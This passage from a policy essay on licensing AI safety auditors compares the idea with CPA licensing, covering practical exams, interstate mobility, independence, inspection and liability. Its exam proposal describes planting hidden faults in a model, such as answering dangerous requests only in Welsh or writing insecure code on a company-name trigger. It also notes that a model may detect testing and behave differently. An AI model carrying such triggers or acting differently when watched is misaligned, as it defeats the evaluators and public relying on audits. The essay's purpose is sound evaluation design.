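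A written examination should cover only statistics, evidence, law and professional conduct. It would catch an auditor who thinks that 300 clean runs prove a model safe, but it wouldn't show that a candidate could find a fault in a model. Auditors could also get much of what it tested from an AI assistant at work. In *Is It All Hype?* (2023), Marc Eulerich and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass the main American accounting examinations, including the CPA exam, when they gave it worked examples and tools such as a calculator.

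A practical test would resemble the job more closely. Examiners could take a model with public weights, train several hidden faults into it and give it to a candidate for a week, with a computing budget and full access. The model might refuse dangerous requests in English but answer them in Welsh, or write insecure code whenever a particular company's name appeared. The candidate would report the faults, the evidence for each and anything left untested. Some candidates would get a model with no planted faults, so that anyone who reported problems everywhere would fail.

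To work out how many faults such a test would need, suppose a competent evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each fault and a weak evaluator has a 50% chance, and that finding one fault makes it no easier to find the next. An evaluator's chance of passing is then the chance of finding at least the required number.

| Planted faults | Needed to pass | Competent evaluator passes | Weak evaluator passes |
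|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |

A test with a single planted fault is hardly better than guessing whether the candidate is competent. A test with ten faults is useful, though it still fails about one competent candidate in eight. In practice the faults wouldn't be independent, because one good method might expose several of them, so examiners would need more faults than the table suggests or would have to spread them over several models. Each fault takes effort to plant and time to find, so a written paper costs far less per candidate.

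Planted faults may also differ from the faults auditors need to find. Examiners can plant only the problems they have thought of, and training a fault into a model leaves traces that candidates could learn to recognise. If preparation courses taught people to look for those traces, a pass would show skill at finding planted faults, but a model that had gone wrong by itself might not have such traces. It would help to change the planting methods each year and occasionally use a real model in which someone had later found a serious flaw, if the candidates hadn't heard about it.

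Despite these problems, the practical test seems clearly better for anyone who will lead the testing of a model, because it measures the ability the public needs. A compliance auditor who checks access logs against Larkfield's list of forty names could reasonably qualify with the written paper and supervised experience. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks for much the same reason. One track could cover records and controls, another cybersecurity and another biological risk. The certificate would have to name the track.

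A licensing scheme for AI auditors would need a way to admit its first members. When states began to license accountants, most allowed people already in practice to continue without meeting the new requirements, which AICPA and NASBA call "grandfathering". Doing the same in AI would give a certificate to everyone who had sold an AI audit, whatever its quality. Without grandfathering, there would be no licence holders to verify applicants' experience, as a rule like the UAA's requires. The least bad way to start might be with a small founding group whose members tested one another on models prepared by outsiders.

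### Three years is a long time in model testing

GPT-4o barely got started on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Less than two years after that model's release, the institute reported that a newer model had finished it. An evaluator with an Illinois-style renewal period could have taken 120 hours of excellent courses at the start, and the test would still have become too easy before the period ended.

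Requiring more hours of continuing education wouldn't solve this, since a person could spend them on lectures about last year's models. Aviation has a better precedent. An American pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, whatever licences the pilot holds. Similarly, a lead evaluator might be required to have helped evaluate at least one model released in the past six months. A regulator could check that from contracts and the lists of personnel in published reports.

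A pilot can rent an aeroplane to meet a recent-experience rule, but an evaluator often needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model in any depth. Under a similar rule for evaluators, a company that disliked a critical evaluator could refuse access until that person's certificate lapsed. The rule would also shut out academics and newcomers. Counting work on public models, or a recent result in a blind exercise, would protect them and make it harder for developers to choose who stayed qualified.

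The five-year threshold in Illinois's restoration rules would also need to change. An accountant who returns after six years has new standards to learn, but the ledgers will be familiar. Someone who stopped evaluating language models six years ago, in December 2020, left nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. That person would need to retake the practical test, although their pass in the statistics paper could still count.

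### What one person's signature can vouch for

No examination could establish that one person has all the skills needed to evaluate Lark 4. Testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons takes at least a biologist who knows which instructions would work, engineers who can draw out the model's abilities and someone who understands the statistics. Testing its resistance to theft takes people with quite different skills. Evaluators also need computing power, a secure place to work and access to the model.

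CPAs face a smaller version of the problem. An auditor of a company with a large pension fund will often rely on an actuary, and must then consider whether the actuary is competent and whether the work makes sense. The auditor who signs still understands most of what the team did, since most of it is accounting. In a frontier evaluation, specialists do the central work. A lead auditor could honestly write, "I planned this work, satisfied myself that each specialist was competent for the part assigned, and believe that the evidence supports our conclusion," but usually couldn't vouch for a biologist's view that a recipe would fail in a real laboratory.

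That limited statement is still useful. Somebody has to decide whether the team tested enough, what to do when two specialists disagree, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An individual certificate could cover those decisions.

The rest of the competence belongs to the organisation. The UAA already partly covers this by requiring a firm permit and peer review as well as the CPA's own licence. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, goes further. Under it, an accreditor examines a laboratory's methods, equipment, staff, records and performance in comparisons with other laboratories. An accreditor of AI evaluators could check containment and results in blind exercises, and try to reproduce old results from the stored settings. California's AB 1405 also covers the team's competence, though without an accreditor.

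A small evaluator, however, may depend on one or two people. If its only biologist resigned in March, a certificate issued in January would no longer reflect its ability to test for biological risk. The UAA requires firms to tell the board within 30 days when owners or the heads of their offices change. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cover the specialists responsible for each kind of test, and accreditation for biological risk should lapse when nobody qualified to test for it remains.

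Neither an accredited organisation nor a certified signatory can make up for poor access. The team that missed the hidden aim in the exercise by Marks and colleagues may have been as skilled as the three that found it with deeper access. Each report therefore needs to state what the team was able to examine, because readers cannot learn this from a certificate.

### The certificates already on sale

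Private bodies have begun certifying people in AI auditing and governance without waiting for the states. ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an established audit credential. Its multiple-choice examination covers the governance and operation of AI systems and the techniques for auditing them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate for AI governance professionals that is open to anyone and concentrates on laws, risks and the management of AI in organisations. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes detailed audit criteria for particular laws and certifies people to apply them.

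These certificates suit different work. An ISACA holder could probably make a good start on Larkfield's access controls, and ForHumanity's approach usefully ties the auditor to stated criteria. An IAPP holder might be the right person to check the safety framework against the statute. None of the three bodies requires candidates to find a dangerous ability in an unfamiliar frontier model, so a legislature would be wrong to accept any of their certificates as proof of competence to give a safety opinion.

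The interviewees in *Going pro?* supported certification but warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to improve quality, and they disagreed about who should provide it. Groves and colleagues concluded that neither certifying people nor accrediting teams would be "a silver bullet". Some practitioners also complained that technical standards narrow the work. An evaluator who must complete a fixed list of tests may have little time to investigate strange results, which may be the important ones in frontier models.

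The British government has chosen to build a profession gradually. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of skills and competencies, in preparation for a certification or registration scheme. Starting with individual practitioners makes sense for the wide market the roadmap covers, where one consultant can often check a recruitment tool, but it suits frontier evaluation less well.

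Fewer people could assess a frontier model than the size of that market may suggest. The department's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance and employed about 12,600 people to work on it, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Many of the others were consultancies and technology companies that offered it among other services. A far smaller group of people can test whether a model would help with biological weapons or deceive its overseers, and developers compete to hire them.

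Demand for signatories would be small too, at least at first. Illinois's audit duty applies only to companies above high thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a few dozen qualified leaders might be enough. With so few candidates, an examination would have a high cost per successful candidate and be hard to calibrate. Tens of thousands of people take the CPA examination every year, so its examiners can see which questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. With thirty candidates, a bad question could go unnoticed for years, and if each state set its own examination, some states might have no candidates.

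## Recognition of a licence across state lines

If Illinois and California each wrote an examination for AI auditors, an evaluator who passed one would want to know whether the other state would accept the result. Accountants took about a century to solve this problem, and their model law had no general standard for recognising other states' CPAs until 1998. Today a CPA can usually work across the country on one licence. Brown (2026) says in *Minding CPA Mobility* that no other state-licensed profession has this arrangement.

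### How a CPA works in another state

Accountants call this right mobility. Suppose a company in Iowa wants tax advice from a CPA whose main office is in Minnesota. If Iowa follows section 23 of the model law, the UAA, the CPA may advise the company in person, by telephone or online without getting an Iowa licence or notifying the state's board. The UAA doesn't mention a fee, but some states expressly rule one out, as West Virginia does in a statute reproduced by FindLaw.

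In return, Elena and her employer automatically consent to Iowa's rules and to discipline by its board. She must stop working in Iowa if her Minnesota licence is no longer valid. Iowa can serve legal papers on her through the Minnesota board, which must investigate any complaint from Iowa's board. Iowa can end Elena's right to practise there, but only Minnesota can revoke her licence.

If Elena moves her main office to Des Moines, she needs an Iowa certificate first. AICPA and NASBA expect this to be routine for someone with the standard qualifications, requiring only an application and a fee.

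Elena must sign an audit report through a firm, so rules for firms also apply. Under the UAA, her Minnesota firm needs no Iowa permit if CPAs own a majority of it, it undergoes peer review, it sends someone with mobility rights and it may lawfully do the same work in Minnesota. It needs a permit if it opens an office in Iowa. NASBA's *Mobility* describes the regime for firms as "no notice, no fee, no escape". It counts 54 of the 55 US jurisdictions as having mobility for individuals but only 35 as having it for firms. Where only individuals have mobility, Elena could give tax advice freely, but her firm might need a permit before she signed an audit report.

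### From the home state's law to the person's record

Until recently, states judged visiting CPAs by their home state's licensing rules, under a test called substantial equivalency. NASBA's appraisal service compared each jurisdiction's rules with the UAA's, which then required the CPA examination, 150 college credits and a year of experience. If Minnesota's rules matched, Iowa generally did not need to check Elena's own education. Illinois wrote NASBA's verification into the earlier wording of its statute, the General Assembly's *225 ILCS 450/5.2*.

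NASBA rated all 55 jurisdictions equivalent but warned that any of them could lose the rating by dropping the 150-credit requirement. This became a serious problem when states that wanted more accountants began to admit people with a bachelor's degree and two years' experience. If Minnesota had lost its rating, even its CPAs with master's degrees would have lost their automatic right to practise in other states. They could have asked for a review of their own qualifications, but they would then have had to notify each state where they wanted to work (Maine Society of CPAs, 2023).

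In July 2025, AICPA and NASBA changed the model law so that states would assess each CPA's own qualifications. Liger-Burton (2025) explains in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* that CPAs from other states must now have passed the examination and met one of three combinations of education and experience. CPAs who already had mobility at the end of 2024 keep it.

States could also have accepted every valid licence, however its holder earned it. NASBA warned that such "automatic mobility" might unconstitutionally delegate legislative power, because one state would decide who was qualified to practise in another. The worry is reasonable, but the old Illinois rule also depended on an outside body's judgement.

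Elena and two Minnesota colleagues, Martin and Ruth, show how much the choice matters. Elena qualified in 2026 with a bachelor's degree and two years' experience, while Martin qualified the same year with 150 credits and one year's experience. Ruth has held her licence since 2005, when she needed only a bachelor's degree.

| Rule in the state they visit | Elena | Martin | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
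| Substantial equivalency, after Minnesota loses its rating | No access; she lacks 150 credits | Individual review | Individual review; her pre-2012 licence can excuse the missing credits |
| Individual qualifications (UAA, 2025) | Access through the two-year route | Access through the 150-credit route | Access, because she already had mobility in 2024 |
| Automatic mobility | Access | Access | Access |

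In February 2026, MNCPA's *When individual mobility goes into effect for each state* listed 26 states that had adopted individual mobility. It was already in force in 22 of them, including California and Illinois. New York's rule was the last of the other four, due on November 21. More states have acted since then, and LCvista's *CPA Mobility Was Never As Simple As A Driver's License* puts the number that have recently updated their mobility laws at roughly 45, but their conditions differ. Georgia accepts any CPA in good standing who has passed the examination, while New York and New Jersey also set requirements for credits, coursework and who supervised the experience. Fewer than 45 states may therefore have copied the UAA's rule.

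The individual rule gives firms more to check. Under Iowa's old rule, Elena's firm had to know where she was licensed. It must now also know how she earned the licence. LCvista says that even the biggest firms mostly had one person tracking such things. LCvista sells software for doing so, and Brown's Illinois CPA Society has a partnership with the product, so both have an interest in stressing the difficulty.

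### Why states trust one another's CPAs

Iowa can accept Elena's licence without assessing her individually because she passed the same examination as Iowa's own CPAs. She also works to the same national standards, so a clean audit opinion means much the same in Des Moines as in Minneapolis. The dispute over credits never affected the examination or the standards, which may be why states could repair mobility so quickly.

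Discipline across state lines depends on boards sharing what they know. Iowa's board can record a penalty against Elena's Minnesota licence in NASBA's national licensing database by emailing a completed template, which NASBA urges every board to do. The UAA requires CPAs to tell their own board within 30 days if another state revokes a certificate, licence or permit. But Elena holds none of these in Iowa, so that duty may not apply if she loses only her right to practise there as a visitor. If Iowa's board forgot to report the penalty, boards in other states might not learn of it.

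AI evaluators have no common examination, no settled standards for safety opinions and no shared disciplinary record. States could create the record fairly cheaply now, because it would only need to list names, reports and findings. The examination and the standards would take much longer to develop.

### One AI audit for several states

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, sells the same Lark 4 in every state and has one safety framework and one set of access logs, so separate state audits would waste scarce evaluators' time. A shared audit is plausible because the state laws are similar. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, California and New York use the same computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, though only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. All three definitions cover a single incident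 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, if a frontier model materially contributes to it in specified ways.

Priya Raman runs an evaluation lab in San Francisco. She registers as an AI auditor when California's register opens in January 2029, and Larkfield hires her to lead its next Illinois audit. Her registration has no legal effect in Illinois, so Larkfield must judge her team by its experience, as it would an unregistered lab from Ohio.

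Priya also wants the report to meet California's requirements. The state's register law, AB 1405, may not apply to an audit that Illinois requires. If it does, she could write: "We examined Larkfield's compliance with its safety framework during 2028. Part A gives our conclusions under Illinois law, and Part B gives the further statements that California law requires."

With some care, one audit could serve both states. The evidence for both parts would be largely the same. Part A would only have to describe material deviations, while Part B would also cover smaller deficiencies and anything within the scope that Priya hadn't assessed. AB 1405 doesn't seem to prevent the publication that Illinois requires.

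Suppose Priya carelessly overlooks a contractor who copied the model's weights. Illinois has no penalty for auditors. California could remove her from its register, but it might have no grounds to do so if AB 1405 doesn't cover the Illinois audit. Priya could then take her next client without having been disciplined. By contrast, Elena would face two boards for a comparable mistake in an Iowa audit.

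Priya can therefore already work across state lines, but without the accountability that CPAs have when they do so. Illinois could fix part of this by making lead auditors accept its jurisdiction before they sign. California could make a serious finding in another state grounds for removing an auditor from its register. Neither change would require the two states to agree on an examination.

Recognising each other's registrations would be worse. If Illinois accepted California's register as proof of competence, a weak auditor could qualify there by filling in a form. The danger is greater than in accounting because Larkfield needs only one auditor for the whole country and could choose one from the state with the weakest requirements. A state with a real entry test would do better to assess the evaluator's own record, including recent work and results in blind exercises, much as Iowa now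 assesses Elena's qualifications.

### Federal pre-emption and a single licence

Congress could replace all these arrangements, because a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, but courts also infer pre-emption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law would obstruct the federal one, or when federal regulation leaves no room for states to add their own rules.

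As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stayed in place unless a court blocked them. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would set national standards for AI audits, would still have to pass both chambers.

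Illinois has tried to protect its audit requirement by deferring only to a federal standard that requires equivalent audits, a condition missing from the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. This condition works only while Illinois is free to decide when to defer. If Congress expressly pre-empted the state's law, developers would have one national rule, but Congress could abolish the only compulsory audit without replacing it.

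Congress could create a single federal licence with or without displacing other state rules. The draft Great American AI Act proposed one for organisations. Accountancy already has a similar federal layer, the PCAOB's registration of audit firms.

Federal permission to do a job can override state licensing requirements. The US Patent Office had registered Alexander Sperry, who was not a lawyer, to represent inventors. The Florida Bar tried to stop him from preparing patent applications in the state, arguing that this was unlicensed legal practice. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not forbid work that his federal registration authorised, though the state could still control other legal work. Similarly, a federally licensed evaluation lab could probably sign federal AI audits in every state, regardless of local accountancy laws.

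If frontier auditors are to be licensed, a federal licence makes more sense than fifty state ones, because too few candidates would sit each state's examination. But a flaw in the federal examination would affect every state. If it admitted people who couldn't find a serious fault in a model, a state with a better test should be able to require that test as well. Congress could allow this by setting a minimum standard without pre-empting stricter state standards.

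### Evaluators from other countries

A foreign accountant can't work in Iowa on a visit as Elena does. Under the UAA, a state grants a certificate to a foreign accountant who has an accepted foreign qualification, meets an experience requirement and passes a qualifying examination. The foreign qualification must come from an official regulator, allow its holder to sign reports on financial statements and be based on equivalent education and examination standards. State boards may rely on an international appraisal board run by AICPA and NASBA to judge the foreign system.

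A rule like this would work badly for AI, because other countries have few official licences to recognise. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have tested many of the leading models, but they would have no foreign qualification to present because Britain doesn't license AI evaluators. Illinois avoids this problem by asking for relevant experience. A British lab could probably meet that requirement if it were independent of the developer.

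Testing laboratories are a more useful precedent. Under an international arrangement, national accreditors inspect one another and then accept results from laboratories the others have accredited. American and British accreditors of AI evaluators could make a similar agreement, once both existed and each had checked that the other's blind exercises were hard enough.

Disciplining a foreign auditing lab would be difficult because it may have no home board to investigate a complaint and no property in the United States. Before the lab signed a report, a state could at least require it to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers. Developers may also be reluctant to send details of an unreleased model abroad, so a foreign team might have to travel to do the audit.

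## Independence, inspection and liability behind a signature

A CPA who signs a careless audit report may have to answer to a state board, another accounting firm that reviews the work, federal inspectors, and a client or investor in court. These checks have still failed accountants' clients and investors several times. A legislature that created a licence to sign AI safety opinions would not automatically get any of these checks, and states have far less power over a foreign evaluator than over a domestic CPA.

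### What independence forbids

The AICPA's code of conduct requires CPAs to be independent of an attest client both in fact and in appearance. A CPA on the team auditing Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Lark 4, could not own any Larkfield shares, accept a fee that depended on the result or make management decisions for Larkfield. She would have to sell even one share that would never affect her judgement, because readers of her report cannot know that it wouldn't.

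The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 adds stricter rules for listed companies. Their auditors may not sell them most kinds of consulting, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. If the company's new finance chief worked on its audit within the past year, the audit firm cannot do the audit. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement with the auditor over its accounts. The auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's disclosure.

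### Peer review and federal inspection

In a peer review, another CPA firm examines a firm's quality controls and a sample of its work, normally every three years. The firm under review chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has some reason to be lenient. New York at first exempted firms with fewer than three CPAs, but its legislature ended the exemption in 2017, according to the New York State Education Department (2026).

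Inspectors from the PCAOB, which oversees listed companies' auditors, are more independent because audit firms don't choose them. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Their most serious finding is that a firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, though the accounts may still have been correct. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a finding.

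| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly pick the riskier ones. They still show that licensed people at well-known firms often sign without enough evidence. Results are worse in some other parts of the market, such as brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

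The improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year, when the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published no study explaining the fall, although it had published one for a smaller fall the year before. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article calls its explanation speculative, since the law keeps firms' challenges to draft findings secret.

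Enforcement has slowed. The PCAOB imposed $17.6 million in penalties in its auditing cases in 2025, half the total for 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity 2025 Year in Review* attributes $17.3 million of that to the period before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, leaving about $300,000 for the rest of the year.

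### Who can sue an auditor

In 1924 the auditors Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and gave it 32 signed copies to show to lenders and others. The importer was insolvent and its books were false. Ultramares, a company that lent the importer money and lost it, sued the auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender with no contract with the auditors could not recover for ordinary carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud if the auditors had no genuine belief in what they certified.

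New York still requires a relationship close to a contract before a third party can sue an auditor for negligence. Many other states also let members of a limited group sue if the auditor knew the client meant to influence that group. Suppose a CPA carelessly audits a bakery, knowing that the owner will show the report to a particular bank. In most states that bank could sue, but a second bank that came across the report a year later probably couldn't.

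Congress gave investors a much stronger claim in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Someone who buys shares issued under a false registration statement, the document a company files before selling them to the public, can sue the auditor who certified the false part. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the auditor was careless, and she usually doesn't have to prove that she read the document. To avoid liability, the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what it certified. Damages cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares. Investors who sue over other misleading statements usually have to prove that the auditor knew of the falsehood or was reckless.

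*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how section 11 works. BarChris built bowling alleys, and its auditor, Peat Marwick, sent a senior accountant to check whether anything had changed since the last audited accounts. He wasn't yet a CPA and had never worked on a bowling company. He asked the managers questions, accepted their answers and verified nothing, so the court rejected the firm's defence. The firm's licence didn't help it, because the court judged the work its employee had done.

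### Andersen, Borgers and the ethics examinations

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. Vibe Agent Making's *The Auditor's Dilemma* reports that Andersen charged Enron $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. It also reports that the partner in charge had a target of raising revenue from Enron by 20%. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

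Andersen's auditors had passed the same examination as other firms' auditors. Their licences did not prevent the firm from collecting consulting fees, because the rules of the time allowed them. The firm's collapse was also a crude punishment, since most of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had never worked on Enron.

In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the Colorado firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with failing to follow auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. According to Compliance Week's *‘Sham audit mill’*, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent suspension from practising before the SEC as accountants.

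Borgers held a CPA licence throughout the period, and its main effect was to let a bad auditor sign opinions. Oliver reports in *Benjamin F. Borgers surrenders Colorado CPA license* that he gave it up about five months after the SEC acted. State law caps the Colorado board's fines at $5,000 per violation for an individual and $10,000 for a registered firm (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 12-100-120*), so the board could not have matched the federal penalty for any single offence.

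But a licensing law did help in Canada. CPA Ontario (2024) announced that Borgers and the firm had pleaded guilty to auditing a company in Ontario without being registered or licensed there. Proving that someone has no licence is much easier than proving that an audit was bad.

Two other cases involved audit firm staff cheating on tests. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million after 49 of its audit staff had shared or received answers to the ethics exams that CPAs take for their licences. Hundreds more had cheated in continuing education courses, and EY had withheld evidence of this from investigators. KPMG had paid $50 million in 2019 after staff cheated on training tests, some by changing the computer settings to lower the pass mark. KPMG staff had also obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the files beforehand.

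The cheating weakens the argument that an ethics examination makes auditors honest, though a licensing body can punish people who cheat. Auditors who know from a stolen list which files will be inspected can tidy them, and those files then reveal little about the auditors' usual work. Testing an AI model may likewise reveal little about its usual behaviour if the model detects the test. Inspectors of AI auditors should therefore choose some files without notice.

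### SOC 2 reports in bulk

Most states' laws let only licensed CPAs sign SOC 2 reports on computer security. This has created a market in signatures. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations. Most aren't CPA firms and can't sign the reports, so some have built networks of small accounting firms that can. Terry O'Brien, a CPA quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, says that any five reports from the worst firms are identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien works for a competitor of those firms, but the AICPA has also changed its guidance in response to the problem.

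The best-known allegations, made in 2026, concern a software company called Delve. In *Delve*, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers according to Corporate Compliance Insights, accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that merely approved them. The group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve replied that it is an automation platform that gives auditors templates and doesn't produce their reports. Accorp, an audit firm named in the affair, denied any affiliation with Delve, Development Corporate reports. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since parted ways with Delve. None of this proves the allegations, but so many nearly identical reports would be hard to explain if auditors had examined each company.

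Peer reviewers had often looked at only one SOC 2 file per firm, which could never reveal that the firm was copying from one report to another. New AICPA guidance, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, tells reviewers who see warning signs to pick several files, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports. A firm that fails the review may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. These are mild consequences for copying, though a state board can go further if someone refers the firm to it.

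If a state allowed only licence holders to sign AI audit reports, a similar market could develop. A company with good testing software but no licence would look for a licensed person willing to sign quickly.

### The client chooses and pays

Clients chose and paid all of these auditors. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that most plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would repeat this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have the largest developers retain licensed IVOs. A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court. A developer would have an incentive to look for the IVO that was easiest to satisfy.

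Lenient auditors may lose their reputations, and then their clients, but leniency is harder to detect in AI safety opinions than in credit ratings. Investors can check ratings against later defaults, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes against which to check safety opinions. Even defaults are an incomplete check. Rating agencies, like auditors, are paid by the companies they assess, and the Progressive Policy Institute defends this arrangement. It finds that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. But an agency can rank bonds in the right order and still rate them all too highly.

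Listed companies usually address this problem with an audit committee. At Larkfield, a committee of outside directors could hire the evaluator instead of the executive who wanted to launch Lark 4. That would help, but directors mainly represent shareholders, who want honest accounts because they lose money on false ones. In a catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on members of the public, who have no directors to represent them.

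Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from going easy on a developer they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues want them for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, along with public disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. The drawback is serious because the field has so few experts. A two-year wait would keep a security engineer who left Larkfield last spring off the team auditing it, even though she might know better than anyone where to look for problems. She could still brief the team.

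A regulator could go further and assign the auditor, paying it from a fund to which every developer contributes. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

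The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of assigning auditors from the effect of repeating their measurements. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Even so, the experiment provides much stronger evidence for assignment than anyone has for audit committees in AI. Assignment would suit compliance audits well, since a second team could check access logs or rerun a test. A developer might need the right to reject an evaluator on security grounds, but the regulator should require the developer to give reasons.

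### Access, equity and confidentiality

An evaluation lab that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. METR took no payment for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 but could do it only because Anthropic gave it access. Suppose Priya Raman's lab criticises Larkfield's model, Lark 4. Without dismissing the lab, Larkfield could give it three days with the next model instead of three weeks and offer the remaining time to a friendlier lab. A rule borrowed from the securities laws, requiring developers to announce when they dismiss an evaluator, would therefore also have to cover cuts in access.

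Many evaluators also used to work for developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that some may hold shares they can't sell for years. Illinois forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and California requires auditors to be independent. A strict version of either rule could exclude some of the most capable evaluators. An evaluator who can't sell her Larkfield shares should at least stay off the Larkfield audit. It is harder to decide whether she may audit a rival, because a damaging report on the rival might raise the value of her shares.

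A lab with few clients depends on them financially even if none of its staff own shares in them. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years, and normally requires the firm to give up the audit after five. A lab whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and there may not be many more companies than that above Illinois's thresholds. A large accounting firm would easily stay below 15% because Larkfield's fee would be a tiny part of its income, but it might hope to sell Larkfield consulting as well.

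Confidentiality is a problem when the developer controls the text of the auditor's opinion. CPAs keep clients' secrets too, but a client cannot edit the opinion. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, although it did neither. Developers have good reasons to hide some details, such as how someone got past a safeguard. A licensing law could let them redact such details while forbidding them to alter the conclusion, the list of limitations or the auditor's statement about what the redactions hid.

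### Who could sue over a wrong safety opinion

Suppose Priya signs an opinion that Lark 4's risk is acceptably low, after skipping tests she should have run. An attacker then uses Lark 4 to make a poison that kills 60 people.

| Who has lost | Most promising claim against Priya's lab | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Breach of contract or negligence | The contract may cap damages, and Larkfield knew more about the model than she did |
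| A hospital that bought Lark 4 after reading the opinion | Negligent misstatement | She must usually have known that the opinion was meant for this hospital or a small group of customers |
| People who bought Larkfield's shares | Section 11, if she let Larkfield put her opinion in its registration statement | Few safety opinions are likely to appear there |
| The victims and their families | Negligence causing physical harm | They must show that a careful opinion would have prevented the attack |

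Besides accountants, Section 11 covers "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", which could well describe a licensed AI auditor. A licence might therefore make it easier for investors to sue Priya.

*Ultramares* would be less of an obstacle to the victims, because it concerned financial loss, and courts have been more willing to let strangers sue over physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman in California slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. An appeals court let her sue the publisher for carelessly endorsing them. The families in the Lark 4 case never saw Priya's opinion, though, so they would have to argue that she had taken on work meant to protect people like them. They would also have to persuade a court that the attacker's crime doesn't excuse her, and that Larkfield would have held the model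 back if she had run the tests.

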